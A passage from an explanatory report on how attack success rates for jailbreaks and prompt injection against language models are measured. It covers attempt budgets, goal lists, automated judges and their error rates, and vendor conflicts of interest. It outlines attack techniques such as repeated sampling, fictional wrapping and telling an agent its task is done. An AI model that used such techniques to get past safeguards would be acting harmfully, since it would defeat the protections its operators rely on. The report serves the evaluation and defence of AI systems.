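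The 83% was measured at an unusually high temperature of 2.0, but repeated sampling also raised the success rate at a more ordinary one. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to the same model 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8. With one response per request, none succeeded. With 100, the rate depended heavily on the judge. Half the requests succeeded according to the stricter of their judges, and all of them did according to a crude one that only looked for words of refusal. One of the researchers read the responses and put the rate at about 42%.

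Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these experiments illustrate how counting works, not how robust models are today. Newer models resist attacks far better, but the number of attempts allowed still matters. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that indirect prompt injection succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one try and 2.0% within 15 tries. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. Comparing Sol's one-try rate with Opus 5's 15-try rate would make the two models look close, even though attacks on Sol succeeded at least ten times as often when both models faced the same number of tries.

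The formula can also overestimate the ASR. With p = 3.1% and K = 15, it predicts 38%, nearly twice the measured 20%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the chance of success as varying from goal to goal, which would explain the gap. If attackers succeed 31% of the time on one goal in ten and never on the others, the average is still 3.1%, but 15 tries will almost always achieve that one goal and none of the others, so the ASR will be about 10%. If the tries are independent, putting the average into the formula therefore gives the highest possible ASR, which is usually an overestimate.

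The same problem arises when converting a many-try rate into a per-try rate. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* offers a formula for this, p ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR)^(1/K), and warns that it assumes identical, independent tries. For Sol's 20% within 15 tries, the formula gives 1.5%, half the measured value. Promptfoo makes a widely used testing tool and, according to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), is now part of OpenAI. A buyer with two reports that used different numbers of tries can't reliably convert one rate into the other and will need the raw results.

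Changing the number of tries or responses allowed can even reverse the ranking of two attack methods. Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1-mini with two methods, and the one that did worse on a single try overtook the other by 15 tries. Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on Vicuna, a small open model. A method that rewrites the request scored 64%, against 32% for one that wraps it in a science-fiction story. When they allowed each method at most five responses, the rewriting method fell to 16% and the story method rose to 66%. They also cut the number of separate searches the rewriting method could start, so the response limit may not explain the whole change.

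ASR also depends on the attack's settings, which gives a tester another way to choose the figure. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one well-known jailbreak method against a small open model in nine versions that differed in persuasion strategy and number of rounds. The best version succeeded on 69% of 100 requests, and the average across versions was 39.7%. At least one version succeeded on 88% of the requests. All three figures are correct, and an assessor could report any of them as the method's ASR.

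### Which goals are on the list

Even with equal budgets, an ASR is only as good as the list of goals used to measure it. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. When they sent the requests without any jailbreak and took one response to each, between 31% and 52% succeeded, depending on the model. In some categories, such as adult content, the rate reached 80% to 94%. Either the models often complied with harmful requests, or many of the requests were harmless.

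Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. The adult category included questions about tips for using adult dating apps and about how subscriptions to adult websites work. They then checked the ten requests in the political category against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one request would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities.

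Many of the ten requests are questions about whether the model *can* do something, such as write persuasive scripts for a campaign. If the model replies "yes, tell me more about your campaign", a judge may record a successful attack even though the model has written no script. In the example responses that Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed, Meta's Llama 3 refused the one request that was clearly forbidden. Their audit covers only ten requests and relies on their own reading of the policy. Others might classify some borderline cases differently, but only a very strict reader would find ten violations.

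Differences between categories are also hard to interpret. A product may have an ASR of 40% for fraud and 10% for hate speech because the fraud requests were milder, so its operator can't conclude from these figures alone that it needs better protection against fraud. Chouldechova and colleagues note that test designers have no established way of making requests equally difficult across categories.

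A simple check is to send the requests without any attack first. Promptfoo recommends this as a test of the request list, because a high success rate at this stage points to badly chosen requests or a poor judge. Nguyen and colleagues add that the plain requests should get as many tries as the attack. Otherwise, the comparison again mixes up the effect of the attack with the effect of repetition.

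An ASR also ignores the opposite mistake, refusing something the product should do. An email assistant that never sent any mail would get 0%, the best possible score. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), written for the AI company Scale AI, counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure too. It also advises clients to agree on what counts as a violation before testing starts. Doing so would have shown that most of the political requests were unsuitable.

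### Sampling error

The measured rate also varies by chance. Suppose an assessor tests 100 independent scenarios and no attack succeeds. If the true rate were 3%, the probability of this result would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result is therefore compatible with any true rate up to about 3%. If attackers sent the email assistant 200 malicious messages a year, a 3% rate would mean about six successful attacks.

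As a rule of thumb, if no attack succeeds in n independent tests, an assessor can rule out only success rates above roughly 3/n. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 tests with no successes. Rates in the middle of the range are uncertain too. Cisco's figure of 86% for GPT-4o came from 50 prompts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 93%.

Larger samples help only if the tests are independent, and automated attacks often aren't. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers in Canada, China and Sweden let two automated tools attack an agent built on a small model, then retrained the model separately on each tool's successful attacks. One tool had found 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282, but the larger set produced the weaker defence. In the worst case, new attacks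 hijacked the model trained on the larger set in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other.

The researchers think that the tools kept reusing a few tricks, such as telling the agent that it had already finished the user's task. Both tools had checks to enforce variety, but the checks compared only wording, and one tool could satisfy its check by changing capital letters. The test was small, with only forty tasks, and the researchers had picked tasks that were already known weak spots. Still, the larger collection did worse in three of the four setups they tried. A vendor that claims to have tested a product with thousands of successful attacks may therefore have used only a few distinct attacks, each worded in many ways.

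The same caution applies to failed attacks. If a product blocks 10,000 variants of one trick, that is strong evidence that it blocks that trick, but weak evidence about how it handles other tricks.

### Reasons to use the rate anyway

Promptfoo objects to comparing a many-try attack success rate with a one-try rate, but it considers counting many tries a valid threat model because attackers often get more than one. Feng and colleagues go further, arguing that the many-try rate is the more realistic measure because attackers can automate their requests and send thousands until one works. A product with a low one-try rate may still be in serious danger from such an attacker.

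Testing every goal thousands of times is expensive, so Feng and colleagues estimate the result from a smaller test. They fit a curve to the differences between goals and use it to predict how the share of unbroken goals will shrink as the tries increase:

1 − ASR(N) ≈ (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

Here n is the number of tries in the small test and N is the number the attacker might make. The exponent α comes from the fitted curve and is small when many goals are very hard to achieve. If the attacker achieves 60% of goals within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the formula predicts about 84% within 1,000. In the experiments, predictions for 1,000 tries based on 100 were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for a simpler method.

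The right number of tries to test depends on the product. Anyone with a downloaded model can try as often as they like. If an operator suspends accounts after ten refusals, attackers get far fewer tries, at least until they open new accounts. A stranger attacking the email assistant can send many messages but usually can't see how it responded, so it's hard to learn from failures. If an assessor reports the success rate at 1, 10 and 100 tries, the buyer can pick the figure that fits their product.

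ASR is also useful for tracking one product over time. If an operator runs the same goals with the same budget and judge after every update, a jump from 2% to 9% is a good reason to investigate, even if nobody can say what 2% means in absolute terms. In an earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (2024), Chouldechova and colleagues wrote that ASRs generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. Their later paper instead sets out the conditions under which such comparisons make sense.

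Keeping the test fixed doesn't guarantee that those conditions hold. If the developers train the next version on the test prompts, the rate will fall even if the product is no safer against anything else. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. The judge may also make more mistakes with one version's style of answer than with another's. Assessors should improve their attacks, but the old and new rates are then no longer comparable unless they also rerun the old attacks.

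Franco's study shows how hard it is to hold everything constant. Across the two kinds of attack used on all the models, Anthropic's Fable 5 had an ASR of 2.7%, and its successor Fable 5.1 had 8.2%. The goals, budget and final judges were the same, but Franco had switched to a newer attacking model before testing Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 may be easier to jailbreak, or the newer attacker may be better at jailbreaking.

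This criticism applies only to tests that aim to produce a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues say that red teaming is often valuable as an "existence proof", which shows that something bad can happen. A penetration tester needs only one success to show that the email assistant can be made to send out the invoices.

### What a report has to disclose

Most of the evidence against carelessly measured ASRs comes from academic papers, and much of it from tests on small open models. Commercial assessors rarely publish their reports, so nobody knows how many make the same mistakes. The claim that they do is an inference, but a reasonable one, because they use similar attacks and automated judges and have less reason to publish their methods.

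A few public scorecards support the inference. 0DIN's *claude-fable-5* page, published by a company that sells a scanner, rates that model "Low Risk" based on an ASR of 0.65%, from 33 successes in 5,049 probes. The page gives no attempt budget, judge or margin of error. If the probes were independent, the margin of error would be small, with a range of roughly 0.45% to 0.9%. But 0DIN advertises "400+" attack probes, so many of the 5,049 were probably repeats or variants. Franco's rates for the same model range from 0.04% for fixed tricks to 5.0% for tree search, so a buyer who doesn't know which kind of attack 0DIN used can't tell whether 0.65% is a good result.

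Other sellers advertise high rates. *FrontierBreach*, a test of AI agents by the security vendor PromptArmor, claims "leading ASR" on models from every major provider. The high figure is supposed to show how good the attacks are. Every ASR depends on both the strength of the attack and the weakness of the target, so a seller can present a high one as proof of the tester's skill or as proof that the client needs help.

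For an attack success rate to be meaningful, the report has to state at least what the assessor counted (goals or attempts), how many there were, and how the assessor chose them. It also has to state the attempt budget, the stopping rule, and whether the attacker could adapt to the product's responses. It has to identify the product version tested, the guardrails switched on, and who or what judged the responses, along with that judge's error rate. The report should also give a margin of error and the success rate for plain requests with the same number of tries.

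An assessor of the email assistant could report all this in a few lines: "We agreed 120 data-theft goals with the client. With up to 15 emails per goal and all filters on, we achieved 9 (7.5%, 95% interval 4% to 14%). Plain requests with the same email limit never succeeded. We confirmed each success by finding the data in our own mailbox."

Some developers already publish this kind of detail. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down prompt-injection results by type of product, number of attempts and safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. An assessor could truthfully have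 reported any of these four rates for the same model, depending on the test conditions.

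## Who decides that an attack succeeded

Few assessors have time to read all the responses from a scanner that sends 5,000 attack prompts. Software usually judges which attacks succeeded, and its mistakes carry over into the ASR. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, scored one jailbreak method with three language models as judges, all with the same instructions. The ASR ranged from 6% to 88%.

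### Three kinds of judge

The cheapest way to judge whether an attack succeeded is a text-matching rule. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports that early jailbreak studies counted a response as a success if it did not begin with a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". Such a rule always gives the same verdict on the same text, but it ignores meaning. In an example from Davis and colleagues, a tester asked a model for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent, and the model instead warned parents that detergent can kill. The warning contained no stock refusal phrase, so the rule recorded a successful jailbreak.

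Rules also miss successful attacks. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule that treated any response containing the word "unethical" as a refusal, including one in which the model announced that it was willing to produce unethical content.

A rule works well when a successful attack leaves a definite trace. Someone testing an email assistant can put a random code in a confidential invoice and then search the attacker's mailbox for that code, without having to interpret what the assistant wrote.

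A trained classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to give one kind of verdict. HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests that Cisco used against DeepSeek R1, comes with a classifier built on Meta's Llama 2 13B. The classifier takes a description of the harmful behaviour and the response, then outputs yes or no. Its verdicts depend on the examples it was trained on, which may be quite different from a newer product's responses.

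The third kind of judge is a general language model with a rubric, a written list of criteria. Under StrongREJECT, a widely used rubric, the model first marks whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing it is. An assessor can rewrite a rubric for each client in minutes. But a general model can misclassify a response as compliant because its tone is helpful. When Davis and colleagues asked a model how to mine cryptocurrency secretly on hacked devices, it began with "Certainly" and then explained how to investigate a break-in to one's own wallet. A language model acting as judge labeled this response a successful jailbreak.

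General models still judge attacks much more accurately than crude rules. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared a keyword rule and GPT-4 with the majority vote of three experts on 100 responses. The keyword rule wrongly counted 53.2% of the failed attacks as successes, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4. Each missed 13.2% of the real successes.

### Measuring a judge's mistakes

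Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts to get an email assistant to write phishing messages. A judge scores the responses, and a person then reads all of them to check. These figures are invented:

| | Judge says success | Judge says failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack really succeeded | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Attack really failed | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that the judge labels as successes, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of reported successes that are real, here 18 of 26, or 69%.

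This judge classifies 90 of the 100 responses correctly, so a seller could truthfully advertise it as 90% accurate, but the ASR it produces is 26% when the true rate is 20%.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. If a is the true rate, the judge correctly counts a share TPR of the successful attacks and wrongly counts a share FPR of the rest:

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

With the figures in the table, that is 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.26.

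False positives matter more as products become safer, because the judge has more failed attacks to misclassify. If only 1% of attacks on the email assistant really succeeded, the same judge would report a success rate of 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99, or 10.8%, and eleven of every twelve reported successes would be false.

The formula covers one response per goal, and repeated attempts make the problem worse. If the judge wrongly flags 10% of failed attempts, its errors are independent, and a goal counts as achieved when any of 15 responses is flagged, then 1 − 0.9^15, or 79%, of the goals the attacker never achieved will be recorded as achieved.

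### Two equally vulnerable systems

A judge can also make one system look worse than another when they are equally vulnerable. In an example from *Comparison requires valid measurement*, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, so a = 0.5 for both. The judge makes different mistakes on each system's style of response. Promptfoo spells out the rates:

- System A (TPR 0.76, FPR 0.16): 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46
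- System B (TPR 0.90, FPR 0.30): 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

A buyer would conclude that system B is easier to attack. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is 80% on both systems.

In practice, a judge's error rate can depend on which model is being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers who found that Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely, which both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often mistook for harm. The judges rarely made that mistake with other models. Error rates can also depend on the attack method. Some jailbreaks add strings of gibberish to the prompt, which may confuse the model into making things up, and judges sometimes mistake the result for compliance.

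Defences may also change how often a judge is right. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compared the HarmBench classifier with human labels on systems with and without defences. The classifier agreed with the labels on 82% of responses in one setting and 90% in the other. If an assessor tests a product before and after the client installs a guardrail, part of the change in ASR could therefore come from a change in the judge's accuracy.

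Anyone who knows the two error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5. For system B it gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, so the apparent difference between the two systems disappears.

Statisticians have used this correction since 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) identifies it as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a standard way to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it outside security. The researchers had GPT-5.4 decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. They labelled 164 pairs by hand and found that GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. They then used those rates to correct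 its verdicts on 65,704 pairs, assuming its error rates were the same throughout.

That assumption is often the weak point. Using the judge's error rates on system A to correct system B's score would give (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 60%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the TPR and FPR are close. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, a one-point error in the uncorrected ASR becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

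A reported attack success rate of zero can be the least informative result. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for AI agents that handle transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that people found, and in one batch it reported no failures. Without human labels, nobody could have known how many failures that batch contained. After 100 independent tests with no reported success, the usual upper limit on the true success rate is about 3%, but it rises to about 15% if the judge catches only one success in five.

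### Tests of scanners

Researchers at Fujitsu, a Japanese IT services company, wrote the two main studies of scanners. In the first, Brokman and colleagues ran four open-source scanners from the second half of 2024: garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval. They sent about 5,000 attack prompts to four language models and labelled more than 1,000 of the responses by hand. All four scanners made notable errors. In the worst case, garak's error rate in detecting successful attacks reached 37%. PyRIT, which used a language model as its judge, was the most reliable.

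Those figures describe old versions of the tools, which developers have since changed. But many of the errors came from rules that still seem easy to get wrong. For example, one of garak's rules looked for a character's name followed by a colon, so it missed a response in which the model left out the colon.

The second study, *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the problem outlasted those versions. The researchers ran a newer version of garak against three models and collected about 23,000 responses in 25 categories of attack. Of garak's built-in judges, 82% were rule-based. The researchers scored every response twice, once with garak's own judge and once with xAI's Grok 4.1 using a general rubric. They called a category unstable if the two verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses.

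By that standard, 22 of the 25 categories were unstable. In six, the two judges disagreed on more than half of the responses. They disagreed on 97% in the category that tests whether a model goes along with false claims, so Garak's report for that category depended almost entirely on the choice of judge.

Erez and colleagues had a third model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, score the responses in the unstable categories to find out which judge was better. Garak's own judges agreed with GPT-5.2 72% of the time, and Grok agreed with it 89% of the time. For requests to write malware, the figures were 21% and 95%. Garak's rules did better than Grok in four categories. One of these tests whether a model repeats text from its training data, which a program can check by comparing strings.

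Erez and colleagues also estimate that attack success rates could shift by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. This worst case is based on the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed. It assumes that each disagreement is an error and that all the errors push the rate the same way, though in practice some would cancel out.

The study's larger weakness is that it treats another language model's labels as the correct answers. The figures of 72% and 89% measure agreement with that model, GPT-5.2, and Grok may look accurate partly because the two models make similar mistakes. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses to check GPT-5.2 and agreed with it on 93% of them, which is reassuring, but the sample was small and only one person checked it.

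Better judging was cheap in this test. Replacing all of garak's judges with Grok added $5.25 to a scan that cost less than $15. Replacing only the judges where the switch would help most raised agreement with GPT-5.2 to 88.6% for an extra $1.66. A firm that sells scans for thousands of dollars could easily afford that.

### Tests of judges against human labels

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 responses that three people had already labelled. Gao works at a firm called Veyon Solutions and declares no competing interests. One of the judges was the HarmBench classifier, and the other three were small general models with a short rubric. By majority vote, the human labellers had counted about 45% of the responses as harmful. The precision and recall that Gao measured imply very different ASRs for the same responses:

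| Judge | Kind | Precision | Recall | Implied ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Trained classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | General model with rubric | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General model with rubric | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | General model with rubric | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The last column is the true rate multiplied by recall and divided by precision. Precision alone can mislead. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly always right when it reported a success, but it missed more than four out of five successful attacks. An assessor who used it could give the client a list of well-founded findings that omitted most of the successful attacks.

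Gao recommends that researchers multiply the ASR by the judge's precision. This removes false positives but, unlike the full formula, cannot restore the successes that a judge missed. It works well for the HarmBench classifier, lowering 53% to 44%, which is close to the human figure, but it only slightly lowers the 8% from Qwen2.5-7B. Gao also found that changing a response can reverse a judge's verdict even when the harmful content remains.

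These results provide little evidence about the best judges available in 2026, because Gao chose small open models that anyone could run for free. Gao also did not tune the rubric, so its wording may explain some of the missed successes. The 596 responses come from the set that HarmBench's developers used to validate their own classifier, which may have given that classifier an advantage.

The same classifier did much worse in a larger study. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, used five attack methods against four open models and collected 6,642 human labels. They then tested four judges, including the HarmBench classifier, on a selection in which half of the responses were harmful, so a coin flip would be right 50% of the time. The judges were on average only slightly better. On direct requests to one model, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of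 the time, although it scored 90% on Gao's responses.

Both results can be correct because of how Schwinn and colleagues chose the responses. They first ran another automatic judge and labelled only the responses it flagged as harmful. That saved them from paying people to read thousands of obvious refusals, but it left mostly hard cases. If 900 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals that a judge always gets right, and it guesses on the other 100, it will be about 95% accurate overall but only about 50% accurate on the hard cases, which are most likely to contain the real successes.

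Because of this selection, the study also cannot show how many harmful responses the first judge missed. Its text appears to swap two percentages, giving 78% as the harmful share and 22% as the harmless share. The accompanying counts are 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses, which would make the harmful share 22%. If the counts are right, nearly four out of five responses the first judge flagged were false alarms.

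That share is probably far higher than in an ordinary assessment. Some attacks used up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gave the first judge many chances to make a mistake. Schwinn and colleagues found that judge errors accounted for much of the apparent success of this kind of attack. They suggest collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

### Whether newer judges solve the problem

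Mu compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses, of 400 and 330. Five of the judges are procedures that run on a general model, and Mu used the same recent one for all five, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8. The best judge, JADES, agreed with the human labels on 92% of the first set and 95% of the second, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. JADES breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each one. StrongREJECT's rubric came second. Judges that asked for a single overall verdict did worse, and one of them had a precision of only 65% on the second set.

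The same rubric seems to work much better with a newer model. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that StrongREJECT caught only 26% of the successful attacks in the second set when it ran on GPT-4o mini, a cheap model from 2024. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 37.5%. Mu measured an F1 of 85% with the newer Qwen model.

Promptfoo gives similar advice from experience: a rubric that defines passing and failing produces more consistent results than the question "Is this response harmful?" But Davis and colleagues found that judges using StrongREJECT's rubric still differed substantially from one model to another. In their own method, one model guesses the request from the response alone. This reduced the range from 82 percentage points to 12, but it missed some real successes.

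The best result for a current commercial model comes from a neighbouring field, the safety of companion chatbots. *CompanionSafe* (2026) compared the judgments of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 with human labels of about 390 conversations as safe or unsafe. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.95, where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement. The model's judgments gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 18.7%, compared with 17.3% from the human labels. An assessor whose judge did that well on the client's own product would hardly need to correct the ASR.

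Good results for one model don't carry over to others, even recent ones. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 models on companion conversations and found false-positive rates from 3% to 90%. GPT-5.4 flagged 26% of harmless conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 23%, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 9%. A buyer therefore cannot assume that the larger model in a family is the more accurate judge.

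The model being tested also matters. In the *CompanionSafe* test, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash judged conversations in which it had played the companion. It rated 1.6% of them unsafe, while people rated 4.7% unsafe. Those percentages represent roughly two and six conversations, which is too few to prove bias, but the gap is still a reason to avoid using a model to judge itself.

Recent judges may also miss the same harmful responses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a low-cost commercial judge. Human labellers found ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed as safe. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, two much more capable models, each caught at most one of the ten. GPT-5.6 Sol also flagged as harmful 25.8% of the harmless responses in a group that Jev had been unsure about.

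However, the models may not have been wrong about those ten. The two people who labelled the responses agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.21, and whenever one of them labelled one of the ten harmful, the other did not. Part of the disagreement between the model judges and the people may be about where harm begins.

The line between a successful and a failed attack is especially unclear for some commercial products. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models judge the same responses. The models were fairly consistent about violence and crime but unreliable about advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of that advice unsafe on the grounds that an AI should not give it, and the other judges disagreed. The study had no human labels, so it shows that the judges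 were inconsistent but not which one was right. If a bank orders a test of its chatbot, the result will probably depend on what the judge has been told about financial advice.

Agents present a different difficulty, because the evidence is often in files and logs. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) gave AI judges the records of what agents had done. Gemini 3 Flash agreed less with the reference judge, mainly because it often did not open the evidence files. Its agreement rose substantially when it opened them.

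Taking a vote among several judges has worked poorly. Erez and colleagues found that a majority vote of three models did slightly worse than the best of the three. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which the judges were almost unanimous and mostly wrong. Lee and colleagues tested two free classifiers on the 30 harmful responses that Jev had confidently missed in a public dataset, and each classifier missed about half. If its errors had been independent of Jev's, one of the classifiers would have missed about three.

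Sellers have published very little about how accurate their own judges are. In one article, Promptfoo tells readers to ask for a judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. It says there that its built-in judges are "tuned across millions of generations" but gives neither rate for them, and the amount of tuning does not show how often a judge is right.

Publishing those rates need not cost much. When Jev's developer released a new version, Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 existing responses for $0.14 in fees and found almost the same weakness. Human labelling is the expensive part, but a vendor can reuse the labels every time it updates the judge.

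### Checking the judge by hand

An assessor can measure a judge's errors by having people read a random sample of responses from the client's own test. The sample has to include responses that the judge counted as failures, because reading only the reported successes measures the judge's precision but not how many successful attacks it missed.

Suppose a judge flags 250 of 5,000 responses, an ASR of 5%. The assessor reads 100 of the flagged responses and finds that 60 are real successes, which suggests 150 among all 250. The assessor also reads 200 of the other 4,750 and finds two missed successes, which suggests about 48 more. The corrected rate is 198 out of 5,000, or 4.0%.

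Most of the uncertainty comes from the second sample. Two misses in 200 are consistent with about 6 to 170 misses among the 4,750, so the true rate could be between roughly 3% and 6% even if the first estimate were exact. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to calculate a corrected rate and its confidence interval from a human-labelled sample. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method, which makes comparisons between products more reliable but requires more human labelling.

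Human labels are useful only if the labellers share a definition of success. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, three experts agreed on 93% of 100 responses, far better than the weak agreement between Lee and colleagues' two labellers. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), based on interviews with red teamers, found that most of them trusted human judgment more than a model's and that eight used some form of human checking, but they had no common standard for choosing the people who do it. An assessor should therefore say who read the sample, what instructions they had and how often they disagreed.

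A person needs to confirm every serious finding, not just a sample, because a client may take a product offline or rebuild it because of a single one. In *SkillSecurer* (2026), three experts independently reviewed vulnerabilities that an AI tool had reported in add-ons for agents, and decided by majority vote which were real. Where possible, the person should confirm a finding by repeating the attack and observing its result, such as the client's invoice arriving in the tester's mailbox.

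*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some instructed to argue against the finding, unanimously agreed that there was a flaw in OpenSSL, a software library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. A single practical test was enough to show that the flaw did not exist.

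## When the assessor also sells the protection

The assessor usually chooses the goals, the number of attempts and the judge, and each choice can change an attack success rate by tens of percentage points. It therefore matters whether the assessor earns more from one result than from another.

An assessor is independent if its income does not depend on what it finds. A firm that also sells the remedy is not independent in this sense, because every failure it finds gives the client a reason to buy. A company that tests its own product is not independent either, because published failures may reduce its sales. Even an assessor with nothing else to sell may depend on the client for repeat business.

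These interests push results in different directions. A guardrail seller gains from an alarming first test and a reassuring retest, while a developer testing its own model gains from reassurance both times. An assessor who hopes to be rehired next year gains from reporting whatever the client wants to hear. A company that has to give a customer a security document wants few findings, but a security team asking its board for money may want many. Nobody knows how often these interests change a report, because so few reports are public.

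### The sales cycle

Schulhoff describes how he thinks a typical sale goes. The security chief of a large company keeps hearing about prompt injection and calls an AI security firm. The firm runs an automated test on the company's models and shows that they can be made to give customers bad advice or write hate speech. The alarmed security chief asks what to do, and the firm offers a guardrail that it says catches almost all attacks. The company signs a large contract.

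Schulhoff calls this account "somewhat speculative" and names no firm or buyer. He believes automated tests always find failures, and objects that the firm will therefore recommend a guardrail to every client, including those whose chatbot has no data to lose.

Some vendors' own documents link their assessments to the protection they sell. Palo Alto Networks' *Remediation Recommendations for AI Red Teaming Risk Assessment* explains that the company's red-teaming reports come with suggested settings for its runtime protection. The software matches each category of risk it finds to a guardrail, such as a prompt-injection filter for security failures or content moderation for toxic output. F5 (2025), an American network security company, launched AI Red Team and AI Guardrails on the same day and promised that customers could turn every finding into an active guardrail "with a few clicks".

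Some firms deliberately connect their tests to their own guardrails. That is not evidence that they sell guardrails to clients who don't need them, and many users of these features will already have paid for both products. Palo Alto Networks' reports also list other measures, ranked by effectiveness and feasibility.

A guardrail is often not the best repair. If a stranger's email can make an email assistant forward invoices, a mail-server rule that stops the assistant from sending to outside addresses is more reliable than a guardrail, but a guardrail vendor earns nothing from it. A buyer can therefore learn something about a firm that sells both assessments and guardrails by checking whether its report ever recommends a repair the firm does not sell.

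### Retests with the same attacks

After installing a guardrail, a client may repeat the test to check whether it works. The results can be very misleading if the vendor built the guardrail from the attacks used in that test.

Suppose an assessor sends 100 stock prompts to the email assistant and 40 succeed. The firm tunes a filter to that stock and sends the same 100 prompts again, and now only one succeeds. Someone else then writes 100 fresh prompts, which also succeed 40 times without the filter. These figures are invented:

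| | Successes without filter | Successes with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Stock prompts, used to tune the filter | 40 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Fresh prompts | 40 of 100 | 25 of 100 |

The firm can truthfully report that the attack success rate fell from 40% to 1%, a reduction of 97.5%. But the filter's makers had tuned it on the prompts used in that test, and a real attacker has no reason to use those. Against prompts the makers had never seen, the reduction was 37.5%.

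In an extreme case, the firm could store the 40 successful prompts and block exact copies of them. The retest would then show no successes, although changing one word in a prompt would get it past the filter. A filter that blocked every request would produce the same result, so a retest also has to include harmless requests.

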